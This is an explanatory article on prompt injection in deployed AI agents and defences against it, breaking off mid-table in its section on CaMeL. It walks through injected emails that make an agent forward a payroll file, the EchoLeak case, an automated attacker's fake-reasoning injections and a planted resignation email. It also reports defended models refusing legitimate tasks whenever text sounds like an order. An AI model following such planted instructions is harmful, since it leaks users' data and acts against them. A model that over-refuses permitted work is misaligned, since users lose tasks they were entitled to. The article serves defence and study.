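# Mitigations for prompt injection and other generative AI harms in deployed agents

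## Agents, prompt injection and other ways agents cause harm

An AI agent is a generative AI model combined with software that lets it use tools to take actions it chooses, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file, filling in a web form or running a program. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent receives a goal, works out the steps and carries them out, reading a great deal of text along the way that neither its user nor its developer wrote. The best-known security problem of agents is prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise. Agents can also cause harm without being attacked, for example by misunderstanding a request and deleting the wrong things. Companies, researchers and governments disagree about whether protection belongs in the model, in the ordinary software around it, with a human supervisor,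 or in the procedures of the organisation that runs the agent.

The word "agent" has no settled definition. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, acknowledged this in its reply to a public request for information from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but identified a common thread: agents determine what to do and then do it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes an agent as typically consisting of at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that gives it tools. US federal bodies now write "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI". An executive order of September 2026 requires the change, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence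 Systems*, though Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still using the old term.

### The four layers of an agent

Anthropic divides an agent into four layers. The model takes in text and produces text, and cannot open a file by itself. The tools are the functions the model can request, such as "read this message" or "send this message to that address". The harness is the software that runs the model in a loop, passes it inputs and carries out its tool calls. The execution environment is the computer or container in which the agent runs, including any limits on files, programs and network connections. Engineers call this environment a sandbox when those limits block access to everything the agent should not touch.

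The harness combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request into one text and sends it to the model. The model outputs either an answer or a tool call. If it outputs a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the text and sends the full text back to the model. This loop repeats until the model outputs an answer.

In most older software, a programmer set the steps in advance. An agent decides its workflow as it runs, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a reply to NIST on behalf of the search company Perplexity. It chooses its next tool partly based on what the last one returned, so whoever wrote the returned text has some influence over what the agent does next.

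Anthropic concludes from the four layers that the harness and the environment matter more than the model in determining how bad a failure gets. A model that falls for a trick in a sandbox with two harmless tools does little damage, but the same mistake on a machine full of passwords is a disaster. Following an actual injection through the layers supports this conclusion. Anthropic also sells finished agents, harness included, which weakens the suspicion that a model company is passing the work on to its customers.

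### An injection, step by step

Suppose Maria, who works in an accounts department, asks her agent to summarise the morning's email. The agent can read her mailbox, search her files and send messages.

The harness sends the model her request, the standing instructions and the list of tools. The model first outputs a call to the mailbox tool. The harness runs the call and adds twelve emails to the text. Eleven are ordinary. The twelfth, from a stranger, asks the assistant to find the latest payroll file and forward it to an outside address before writing any summary. This request may be in white letters on a white background or halfway down a dull paragraph about compliance.

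The harness now gives the model this longer text. If the injection works, the model next outputs a call to the file search instead of the summary Maria expected. The harness runs the search and adds the payroll file to the text. The model then calls the send tool with the file and the stranger's address, and the harness sends the message. Finally, the model writes the summary, which may be a good one, and Maria reads it without noticing that anything went wrong.

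Every tool worked as usual, with permissions Maria had given, and the stranger didn't steal a password or break into a computer. But each layer offered a chance to stop the attack. The model could have reported the request instead of acting on it. Without a send tool, the agent would have had no obvious way to pass the file on. The harness could have paused to ask Maria, and the environment could have refused to deliver anything to an unknown address.

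OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies a framework from security engineering to agents. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the source is the email and the sink is the send tool. Any email account can serve as a source because anyone can write to it.

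Real injections have become better written than one might expect. OpenAI published part of an email that outside researchers tried on ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a colleague's follow-up about restructuring materials, with action items and a passing claim that the assistant is fully authorised to look up an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. The published part never tells the model to ignore its instructions. In testing, the email worked half the time with one particular user request, but that rate is specific to that email and request and can't be generalised to other agents.

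### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. It receives the developer's instructions, Maria's request and the stranger's email as one sequence. The harness can put markers between the parts, and developers can train a model to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are tokens too, and the training makes the model more likely to weight the parts as intended without guaranteeing that it will.

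Older software had a problem that looks the same, called SQL injection. Programs use the language SQL to query databases, and a careless website builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor types, such as a customer's name. A malicious visitor can type a quotation mark, which ends the name early, followed by a command, which the database then runs. Parameterised queries prevent this. The website sends the command with an empty slot for the name, and the database works out the command's structure before the visitor's text goes into the slot. The database then treats everything in the slot as a name, even if it contains a command.

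In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised query, the fix for SQL injection. Parameterised queries work because a database handles commands and values differently, so an engineer can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token and has no separate place for data such as an email. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion by arguing that plain text does the job of program code in an agent, because it steers which tools the model calls, and that text encountered partway through a task can act as a new prompt.

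The problem is harder because Maria will often want her agent to act on an email. If a colleague writes to move a meeting, for example, the agent should move it. Even if a label perfectly identified which text came from an email, the agent would still have to judge whether Maria would want it to obey this request from this sender, and it may know little about the people and circumstances involved.

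David C therefore suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with less access tricks into using its access on their behalf. Engineers can fix ordinary confused deputies, but he thinks they can only make a language model less likely to be tricked and limit the harm when it is. Where the remaining risk is too high, they may have to do without the model. He sees "a good chance" that the problem will never be properly fixed. His argument, which is based on how models are built, shows that nobody can guarantee a model won't be tricked, but how often a particular email tricks a particular model has to be measured.

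OpenAI uses a different comparison, a customer service worker who can issue refunds and hears false complaints all day. A sensible company caps the refunds because it doesn't expect the worker to spot every liar. OpenAI and David C therefore agree on limiting the damage. They seem to differ on how well the deputy itself could learn to resist manipulation. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist this sort of manipulation better than a person would, but adds that such a model will not always be practical or affordable.

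### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI in May of that year as "command injection", and the programmer Simon Willison popularised the current name in September.

Those early attacks were mostly direct. In a direct prompt injection, the user types text that overrides the developer's instructions, and the developer is the one harmed. For example, instead of entering a sentence to translate, a user tells a translation service to forget about translating and write something rude, and it does.

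In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into content that the agent reads during a task, such as a web page, an email or a calendar entry. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent, and the person harmed is usually the user. Kai Greshake and colleagues described this form in 2023, when they used hidden text on a web page to override a chatbot's rules. In the security literature, "untrusted content" means anything the agent reads that a third party could have written or altered, which is most of what an agent with a browser and a mailbox reads. Some attackers want to influence a decision rather than obtain a file. In David C's example, a job candidate hides a line in his CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve him for interview.

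People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. A jailbreak gets a model to break the rules its maker trained into it, for example by explaining how to build a weapon. An injection need not break any of those rules. Maria's agent forwards files whenever she asks, and the problem here is that the request came from someone else. A model that refuses every forbidden request could therefore still forward the payroll. Some attacks combine the two by putting a jailbreak inside the injected text.

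### EchoLeak

Maria is invented, but the same problem has occurred in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial assistant that answers employees' questions using their own emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract internal data from Copilot by sending an employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case in detail. The employee did not have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it would retrieve the outsider's email along with internal documents, and the instructions in the email would cause it to leak internal data. Aim Security told Microsoft privately, Microsoft fixed the service in May, and both companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June 2025.

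The flaw's catalogue number is CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, classifies it as "command injection", the family of flaws that David C wants people to stop comparing it with.

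In the EchoLeak case, Copilot could not send email by itself, and the data escaped through the way the product displayed its answer. A list of an agent's tools therefore does not necessarily include all of its sinks. Microsoft already filtered for injected instructions and limited links and outside connections, but the researchers got past all of these defenses. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an injection that led to data theft from a production system. That slightly overstates what happened, because researchers carried out the attack and Microsoft knew of no customer who had been harmed. The case shows that the attack was possible against a real product, but not how often criminals try it.

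*Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a weakness similar to Copilot's in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. OpenAI fixed the weakness in August 2025. The outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and browsers might not have seen it.

### Harms of other kinds

In all these examples, the harm is that private information the agent is allowed to read reaches someone who isn't allowed to read it. An agent can also cause this without an attacker, for example by putting a confidential figure in a message to the wrong person. Other harms have less to do with secrecy.

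Many agents keep notes from one task to the next. Corrupted memory means a false or planted note that the agent goes on using after the note's source has disappeared. Anthropic observes that any scan of the incoming text happened long before the agent acts on the note, so the action looks like normal work. A compromised tool is one that somebody has altered to return manipulated content or copy data out. Tools on other people's servers carry most of this risk, because their operators can change them after the user has approved them.

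An agent's false statements cause harm when a person or another program acts on them. Li and colleagues extend this concern to decisions that people make later, when they are no longer using the agent. Lastly, an agent can misread an instruction, staying within its permissions and pursuing the user's goal but in a way the user did not want. For example, a user might ask it to "delete last month's emails from this person", and it deletes everything from last month and everything from that person.

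In that last case, a filter has no malicious text to find. NIST, NSA and CISA make the same distinction. They reserve the term "SI control incident" for significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed, and a footnote excludes prompt injection, which it classes among instructed actions. Under that definition, the loss of Maria's payroll file would be an ordinary attack, while the over-zealous deletion could be a control incident if it broke a limit the operator had set.

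### Degrees of supervision

A person can oversee an agent more or less closely, and the inbox shows how much the differences matter.

- Approval of each action: the harness stops before the agent acts and shows an approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse. Maria would see the payroll file and the strange address before the message left.
- Approval of a plan: the agent sets out its steps, the person accepts or corrects them, and the agent goes ahead. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has a mode that only reads until the user has seen a plan. Maria, however, would have approved "read the emails, write a summary" before the agent came across the stranger's message, so her approval helps only if the harness then holds the agent to the plan.
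- Live watching with power to stop: the agent does not wait for permission, but the person sees the steps as they happen and can interrupt. Maria would have to wonder why a summary needs a file search, and she might have a few seconds to do it in.
- Review afterwards: someone reads the record of what the agent did. The file has gone by then, though the company at least finds out and can warn its staff.
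- None: nobody looks unless something visibly goes wrong.

Direct human supervision means that a person follows the agent's work as it happens and can refuse or stop its actions. Approving each action or watching the agent live counts as direct supervision if the person is paying attention, but approving a plan and then not following the work does not.

Close supervision also takes time. Anthropic argues that if a person must approve every step, much of the benefit disappears and the person might as well do the job directly, but it still wants to keep such approvals as a backstop. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with "limited human supervision", and say the practices may also suit those who deploy such agents.

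## The case for training models to resist and filtering what they read

A model that resists injections by itself doesn't take up the user's time the way step-by-step approval does, and it can also leave the agent free to do its whole job. Removing the send tool from Maria's agent would stop it from forwarding the payroll file to the stranger, but also from answering a colleague who wants to move a meeting. Telling the stranger's email from the colleague's requires reading both and relating them to what Maria asked for, which the model already does.

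Training the model to resist injection also helps with tasks that nobody foresaw. Engineers need to know roughly what an agent will do before they can write its access rules. Anthropic points out that an agent built for one workflow can have a narrow set of tools, but an agent for open-ended tasks needs broad access, so other layers have to provide more of the security. A model that has learned to recognise planted instructions may still recognise one that arrives through a tool that didn't exist during training.

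Finally, this defence can improve with each new model, whereas access rules don't improve just because someone releases a better model. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a "flywheel" in which developers use the attacks found by current models to train future ones.

### Marking untrusted text

The method that takes the least effort leaves the model unchanged and alters the text it reads. The harness marks the untrusted document and adds an instruction explaining the mark. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) named this approach "spotlighting" and described three versions of it in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*.

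Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document and tells the model not to follow any instructions between them. Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so the request in Maria's inbox would read "forward^the^payroll^file" and the model would see the mark at every word. Encoding rewrites the whole document in a scheme such as base64, which looks like gibberish to a person but is readable to a capable model.

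The Microsoft team tested these defences on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an injection that told the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model did what the attacker wanted. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without protection, more than half the attacks worked. Telling it not to take instructions from the document made almost no difference. Delimiters roughly halved the rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding reduced it to zero. Datamarking did not lower performance on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at its tasks but had much less effect on GPT-4.

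The models behind these results are now obsolete, and a demand for one keyword is a far cruder attack than the email about restructuring materials that worked on ChatGPT. Even in 2024, Hines and colleagues advised against relying on delimiters, because an attacker who learns the closing symbol can type it and continue writing outside the delimited text.

Google later tried a variant on its Gemini models that inserted a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger the model. This suggests that the markers disrupt the attack's wording more than they show the model where the text came from, which was the original explanation. The newer explanation is less encouraging because it gives attackers a reason to look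 for wording that still works with the markers inserted.

Delimiters have performed poorly since. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used them to protect Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against injections that imitate the chat format's own markers. The attacks succeeded 45.7% of the time with delimiters and 46.2% with no defence.

### The instruction hierarchy

A more ambitious approach trains the model to give different weight to text from different sources. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed that OpenAI's models rank the developer's standing instructions first, then the user's messages, then anything a tool returns. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits with the higher-ranked ones and otherwise ignore it.

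They taught this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed them at different ranks and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. For web pages, they had another model write injections into search results and trained the model to give the same answer it would have given to the clean page.

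This improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack the team had kept out of training, including injections through tools other than the browser. The second result is early evidence for the claim about unforeseen tasks. The model also did worse on two sets of harmless requests designed to look suspicious, and the team expected powerful attacks to keep working.

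The 2024 training taught the model to ignore every instruction in web pages and tool results. Under this blunt rule, Maria's agent would have ignored her colleague's instructions as well as the stranger's. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the rule needed refining.

OpenAI has since added a rank for developers between the system's instructions and the user's. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the whole ranking with sets. Let B₀ be all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that would satisfy the instructions at rank i, counting down from the top. Then:

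Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

Each rank of instructions narrows the model's choice of responses. If a rank would leave no possible response, the model disregards it. For example, if the system's instructions forbid revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model disregards the user's request.

The payroll email is harder for this rule than it looks, because an agent can give Maria the summary she wants and also send the stranger the file. The sets overlap, so the formula taken literally would let the agent send the payroll. To prevent that, the model must also treat text from a tool as having no authority to start a new task. The 2024 version did cover this case, since it counted unrelated instructions as conflicting.

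Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They used tasks simple enough for a short program to grade, such as keeping a PIN secret. An attacker model wrote a lower-ranked message, repeatedly tested it on the model in training and revised it, and the final version became the training example. To discourage blanket refusals, they included tasks in which refusing was wrong, for example because the password wasn't confidential.

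Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Scores in science and mathematics held steady, but two other measures fell slightly. The model's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, in ordinary conversations fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

A ranking helps only if the harness assigns each text the right rank. OpenAI's developer guide *Safety in building agents* warns against putting untrusted text in developer messages, because the model would then give that text more weight than the user's messages.

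### Fine-tuning on injected examples

StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues published in 2024, trains a model to separate instructions from data. Each training example contains a legitimate request and data with an instruction planted in it. The target is the response to the same data without the planted instruction, and training makes the model more likely to produce it. SecAlign uses the same kind of input but adds a second response that obeys the attacker, and trains the model to prefer the response that serves the user.

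Ignoring every instruction in the data is more suitable for a program that only summarises or translates than for Maria's agent. The training attacks were also limited, as He and colleagues note, because both methods used templates or injections written by hand. They add that earlier studies of Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, found almost no successful attacks when the attack text was fixed in advance, although attackers who adapt their text to the defence succeed more often.

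This kind of training can seriously reduce utility, the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes with the defence switched on. He and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on clean target actions, as StruQ does, and tested them on 97 attack-free tasks from AgentDojo, a public test set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging work. With one collection of training attacks, Qwen3-4B's completion rate fell from 61.9% to 49.5%, and Llama-8B's fell from 40.2% to 15.5%.

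This is likely because the models learned to stop whenever a text sounded like an order. Reinforcement learning on the same attacks did less harm, leaving the two models at 54.6% and 29.9%, because it rewards a model for finishing the task in its own way rather than for copying a recorded solution. The claim that training keeps an agent fully useful therefore holds for some training methods but is badly wrong for others.

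### Reinforcement learning against automated attackers

The supply of hand-written attacks is limited, and a model can memorise them. Developers have therefore started to train attacker models too. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that the company built to attack Atlas, its browser agent. The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of the agent's simulated reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to improve the injection and repeats this several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that succeed.

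One of these attacks was an email that instructed the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI retrained the agent and released the new version to all Atlas users. It also wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people.

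GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, is a much larger version of the same idea. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained the attacker and a group of defenders at the same time, using about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's main models. In each round:

1. The software picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
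2. It gives the attacker one place to write, for example an email body or part of a web page.
3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits one.
4. The defender meets the submitted text partway through its task and carries on from there.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it reaches its goal within the rules, and the defender earns one if it resists and still finishes the user's task.

The last condition matters because a defender that refuses everything earns nothing.

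Late in training, the attacker, GPT-Red, began to write text that looked like the defender's own reasoning, and the defender treated this text as conclusions it had already reached. In OpenAI's tests, this fake reasoning worked against GPT-5.1 about 95% of the time. GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

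To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI re-created a 2025 competition in which human testers had attacked agents. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers. According to the paper, people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. It used the weaker half of a set of attacks for training and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back one dataset from each area of work and excluded agentic programming from the training. On these held-out tests, GPT-5.6's resistance rose to between just over 50% and 89%, and some of the remaining failures were grading errors. In the re-created competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. None of the human-written attacks from the original competition worked, after correcting for one grading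 mistake. OpenAI found no loss of general ability.

This is the best evidence that a model can become much harder to hijack and remain useful. The training included no examples of agentic programming, which supports the claim about unforeseen tasks. But OpenAI built the attacker, the training and most of the tests. A low score against GPT-Red could partly mean that GPT-5.6 has learned the patterns in GPT-Red's attacks. The human attacks are a better check on that, although people wrote them for older models and had no chance to look for weaknesses specific to GPT-5.6.

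### When more attacks teach less

Training agents on a larger collection of attacks doesn't necessarily make them harder to hijack. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported that agents trained on more attacks were easier to hijack. The underlying study, *PIPETTE*, compared these agents with others trained on a smaller collection, so it didn't show that training makes agents worse than no training.

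Researchers ran two existing attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.8% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.4% and produced 4,282. They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each set of injections, and tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks that neither had seen. Under the most successful attack, the copy trained on PISmith's injections failed on 19 tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's failed on 11.

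The team repeated the comparison with Llama-8B and with ordinary fine-tuning. The larger collection did worse in three of the four comparisons and better in one, but every gap except the original one was only one or two tasks out of 40. Zorz also points out that simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected Qwen3-4B on all 40 tasks, so the failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use. The result is suggestive, but it rests mostly on a single comparison between small models.

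The explanation is more convincing than the count. Rewarding an attack tool for each success does not push it to find a second trick once it has one that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. Both tools included measures to encourage variety, but these tracked only differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on the resulting attacks learns little about other tricks, because it sees thousands of versions of the same few.

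He et al. tested this by sorting the successful injections by technique, then scoring from 0 to 1 how well the techniques found so far could explain a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stalled or drifted down after the early rounds, although both tools kept collecting injections.

They also built an attack tool, part of their PIPETTE system, that gets extra reward when a successful attack uses a new technique. It reached about 0.6. Its collection was the largest, with 8,299 injections against Qwen3-4B, yet the agents trained on it were the hardest to hijack in all four comparisons. So a large collection isn't harmful in itself. The number of different tricks it contains seems to be what matters, although the collections also differed in other ways.

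OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* observed that automated attackers "often repeat known attack strategies", and *AutoPI* (2026) describes most earlier injection tools as optimising for success without making diversity an explicit goal. GPT-Red's developers found that an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so they trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses, where an attack that worked on one often failed on another. A developer who says an agent has survived thousands of attacks should therefore also say how many kinds of attack were tried.

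### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate program, often a small language model, that sorts text into attacks and everything else. An input classifier scores each document before the agent reads it, and if the score is too high, the harness removes the document or raises an alarm. An output classifier does the same with the agent's answer or its next tool call. A third kind checks the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, for patterns that appeared when the model read injections during testing.

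Developers can retrain a classifier without changing the model it protects, and the classifier may catch attacks that the model misses. Anthropic uses three kinds of classifier together with reinforcement learning and approval prompts, but warns that a classifier tuned to one pattern of attack will miss others.

Results for different defences usually come from different tests, and in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) caution against comparing them directly. However, He and colleagues tested several defences on the same tasks. The table gives their averages for Qwen3-4B over five fixed attacks on AgentDojo. PromptGuard and PIGuard are input classifiers, and CaMeL is software outside the model that fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted.

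| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks finished under attack | User tasks finished without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Delimiters | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| User's request repeated after the untrusted text | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.0% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE training | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

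PromptGuard's performance varied widely by type of attack. It stopped every attack of the two crudest kinds but let through 31% of those that imitated the agent's own tools. The two classifiers did no harm when there was no attack, but under attack they discarded the entire document, including whatever the user needed from it. A trained model can ignore one sentence and use the rest, which is why PIPETTE's agents finished so many more tasks. PIPETTE's developers ran this comparison themselves and used fixed attacks, which are the easy case, but the advantage in utility probably isn't an accident of the test because it has an obvious cause.

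A classifier that filters real mailboxes can also raise mostly false alarms, because almost everything in them is harmless. Suppose that one document in 10,000 contains an attack, and that the classifier detects 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. In a million documents, it would catch 99 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless documents. About one alarm in 100 would be real.

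If p is the share of documents that contain attacks, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). If one document in 10,000 contains an attack and the false alarm rate is 1%, only about one alarm in 100 is real, even with perfect detection. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. On a test set where half the documents contain attacks, 99 out of 100 of the same classifier's alarms would be real, so a good test result can be a misleading guide to performance in use.

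If Maria gets twelve emails every morning, this classifier wrongly flags one about every eight working days, and she gets a real attack about once in three years. If the harness deletes whatever the classifier flags, she loses around 100 legitimate emails for each attack it stops. If it shows her a warning instead, she will learn to dismiss it.

A second check on the flagged emails would help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about half of the emails flagged by both checks would be real attacks. But two classifiers that look for similar signs will tend to make the same mistakes, especially when the attacker writes an email that looks like ordinary business.

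### Attacks that resemble ordinary mail

According to a March 2026 article by OpenAI, an early attack could be as simple as placing a direct instruction to AI agents in a Wikipedia article. As models learned to ignore such instructions, attackers increasingly turned to social engineering, the manipulation of people through false pretexts. OpenAI says the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering more than direct commands.

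OpenAI concedes that this undermines filtering. It says "AI firewalling", its term for placing a classifier between the agent and the outside world, doesn't usually catch a fully developed attack of this kind. Detecting one amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A filter that has only the email about restructuring materials can't check whether last Thursday's meeting took place or whether the company has a compliance system at that address. In its developer guide, OpenAI still recommends filters as "an effective first wave of protection", though it calls those in its own product "not foolproof". These positions are compatible because a filter can easily remove crude attacks, which may well be most attacks.

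The concession weakens the case for training less. The agent has Maria's request and can often look up the rest, so it only has to recognize that nobody asked it to submit an employee's details anywhere, not determine whether the email is a lie. OpenAI writes that most attacks it knows of on ChatGPT fail because safety training causes the agent to refuse. For the attacks that succeed, OpenAI relies on a check outside the model that looks for information from the conversation in outgoing web requests and either blocks the request or asks the user.

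## The case for enforcing limits outside the model

The check that OpenAI runs on outgoing web requests is ordinary software, and it works the same whether or not an attacker has fooled the model. Many security engineers want to build the main defence this way. They assume some injections will succeed, and they let software outside the model decide which actions the agent may take. Good limits would keep Maria's payroll file where it is even if the model followed every instruction in the stranger's email.

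Limits should be enforced outside the model mainly because attackers can try again. Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), is suspicious of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because in web application security 95% is "very much a failing grade". If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, the attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding by the 14th attempt and a 95% chance by the 59th.

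Real attempts aren't independent, because an agent that resists one trick often resists similar ones. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, as a programming agent. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The formula would have predicted 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, so the actual risk grew more slowly. A better model lowers the risk from a single attempt, but the risk still grows with more attempts.

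In computer security, a reference monitor is software that checks every access a program attempts against a policy. As Narisetty and colleagues recount, a 1972 study for the US Air Force required that nothing can bypass the monitor, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to verify. A language model fails at least the last requirement, which a few hundred lines of code that compare an email address with a list can meet.

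### The dual-model pattern

Most of the designs descend from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposes splitting the agent's work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model processes the untrusted text and has no tools. The controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them.

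Suppose Maria asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1, and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1, so the controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as $VAR2. The privileged model outputs "Your latest email, summarised: $VAR2", and the controller replaces $VAR2 with the summary on Maria's screen.

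If the email contains a request for the payroll file, the quarantined model may try to comply, but it has no tool for doing so. The controller never passes the quarantined model's free text to the privileged model. It can pass on only an answer chosen from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "complaint", after checking that the answer is on the list.

Displaying the assistant's output can still leak data. A manipulated summary might contain a link with private text packed into its address, or an image that the browser fetches from the attacker's server as soon as the summary appears. Willison therefore wanted assistants to show links and images only from approved sites. He wrote this two years before EchoLeak, in which Copilot leaked data by displaying its answer. Maria could also follow a summary's instructions to copy scrambled text and paste it into a website, which no rule about links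 would prevent.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. It also had a gap he didn't notice at the time, because the quarantined model's output can become part of a tool call even though that model can't call tools itself.

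### CaMeL and the file for Bob

Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out the gap in 2025 and built a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using the example of a request to send a document to a colleague, Bob.

Suppose Maria asks an agent, "Send Bob the file he asked for in our last meeting. His address is in the notes." The notes are a shared document, and an attacker who can edit it has replaced Bob's address with their own.

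CaMeL's privileged model writes the entire plan as a short program, in a restricted version of the language Python, before anything opens the notes. In words, the program is:

1. Find the notes of the last meeting and call them `notes`.
2. Have the quarantined model find Bob's email address in `notes`. The result must have the form of an email address. Call it `address`.
3. Have the quarantined model find the name of the file Bob wanted. Call it `name`.
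4. Fetch the file with that name and call it `file`.
5. Send `file` to `address`.

The attacker can't add a step, because the model that wrote the plan will never read the notes. Under the original dual-model pattern, however, the attacker would still receive the file without changing the plan, because the quarantined model would find the false address and the controller would put it into step 5.

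CaMeL prevents this by running the program in its own interpreter, which attaches tags to every value. The tags, which CaMeL's developers call capabilities, record where a value came from and who may read it. A value computed from another value inherits its history. Here the tags might look like this:

| Value | Where it came from | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `notes` | A shared document | No | Everyone at the meeting |
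| `address` | `notes` | No | Everyone at the meeting |
| `name` | `notes` | No | Everyone at the meeting |
| `file` | The company's drive, selected by `name` | No | Maria and Bob |

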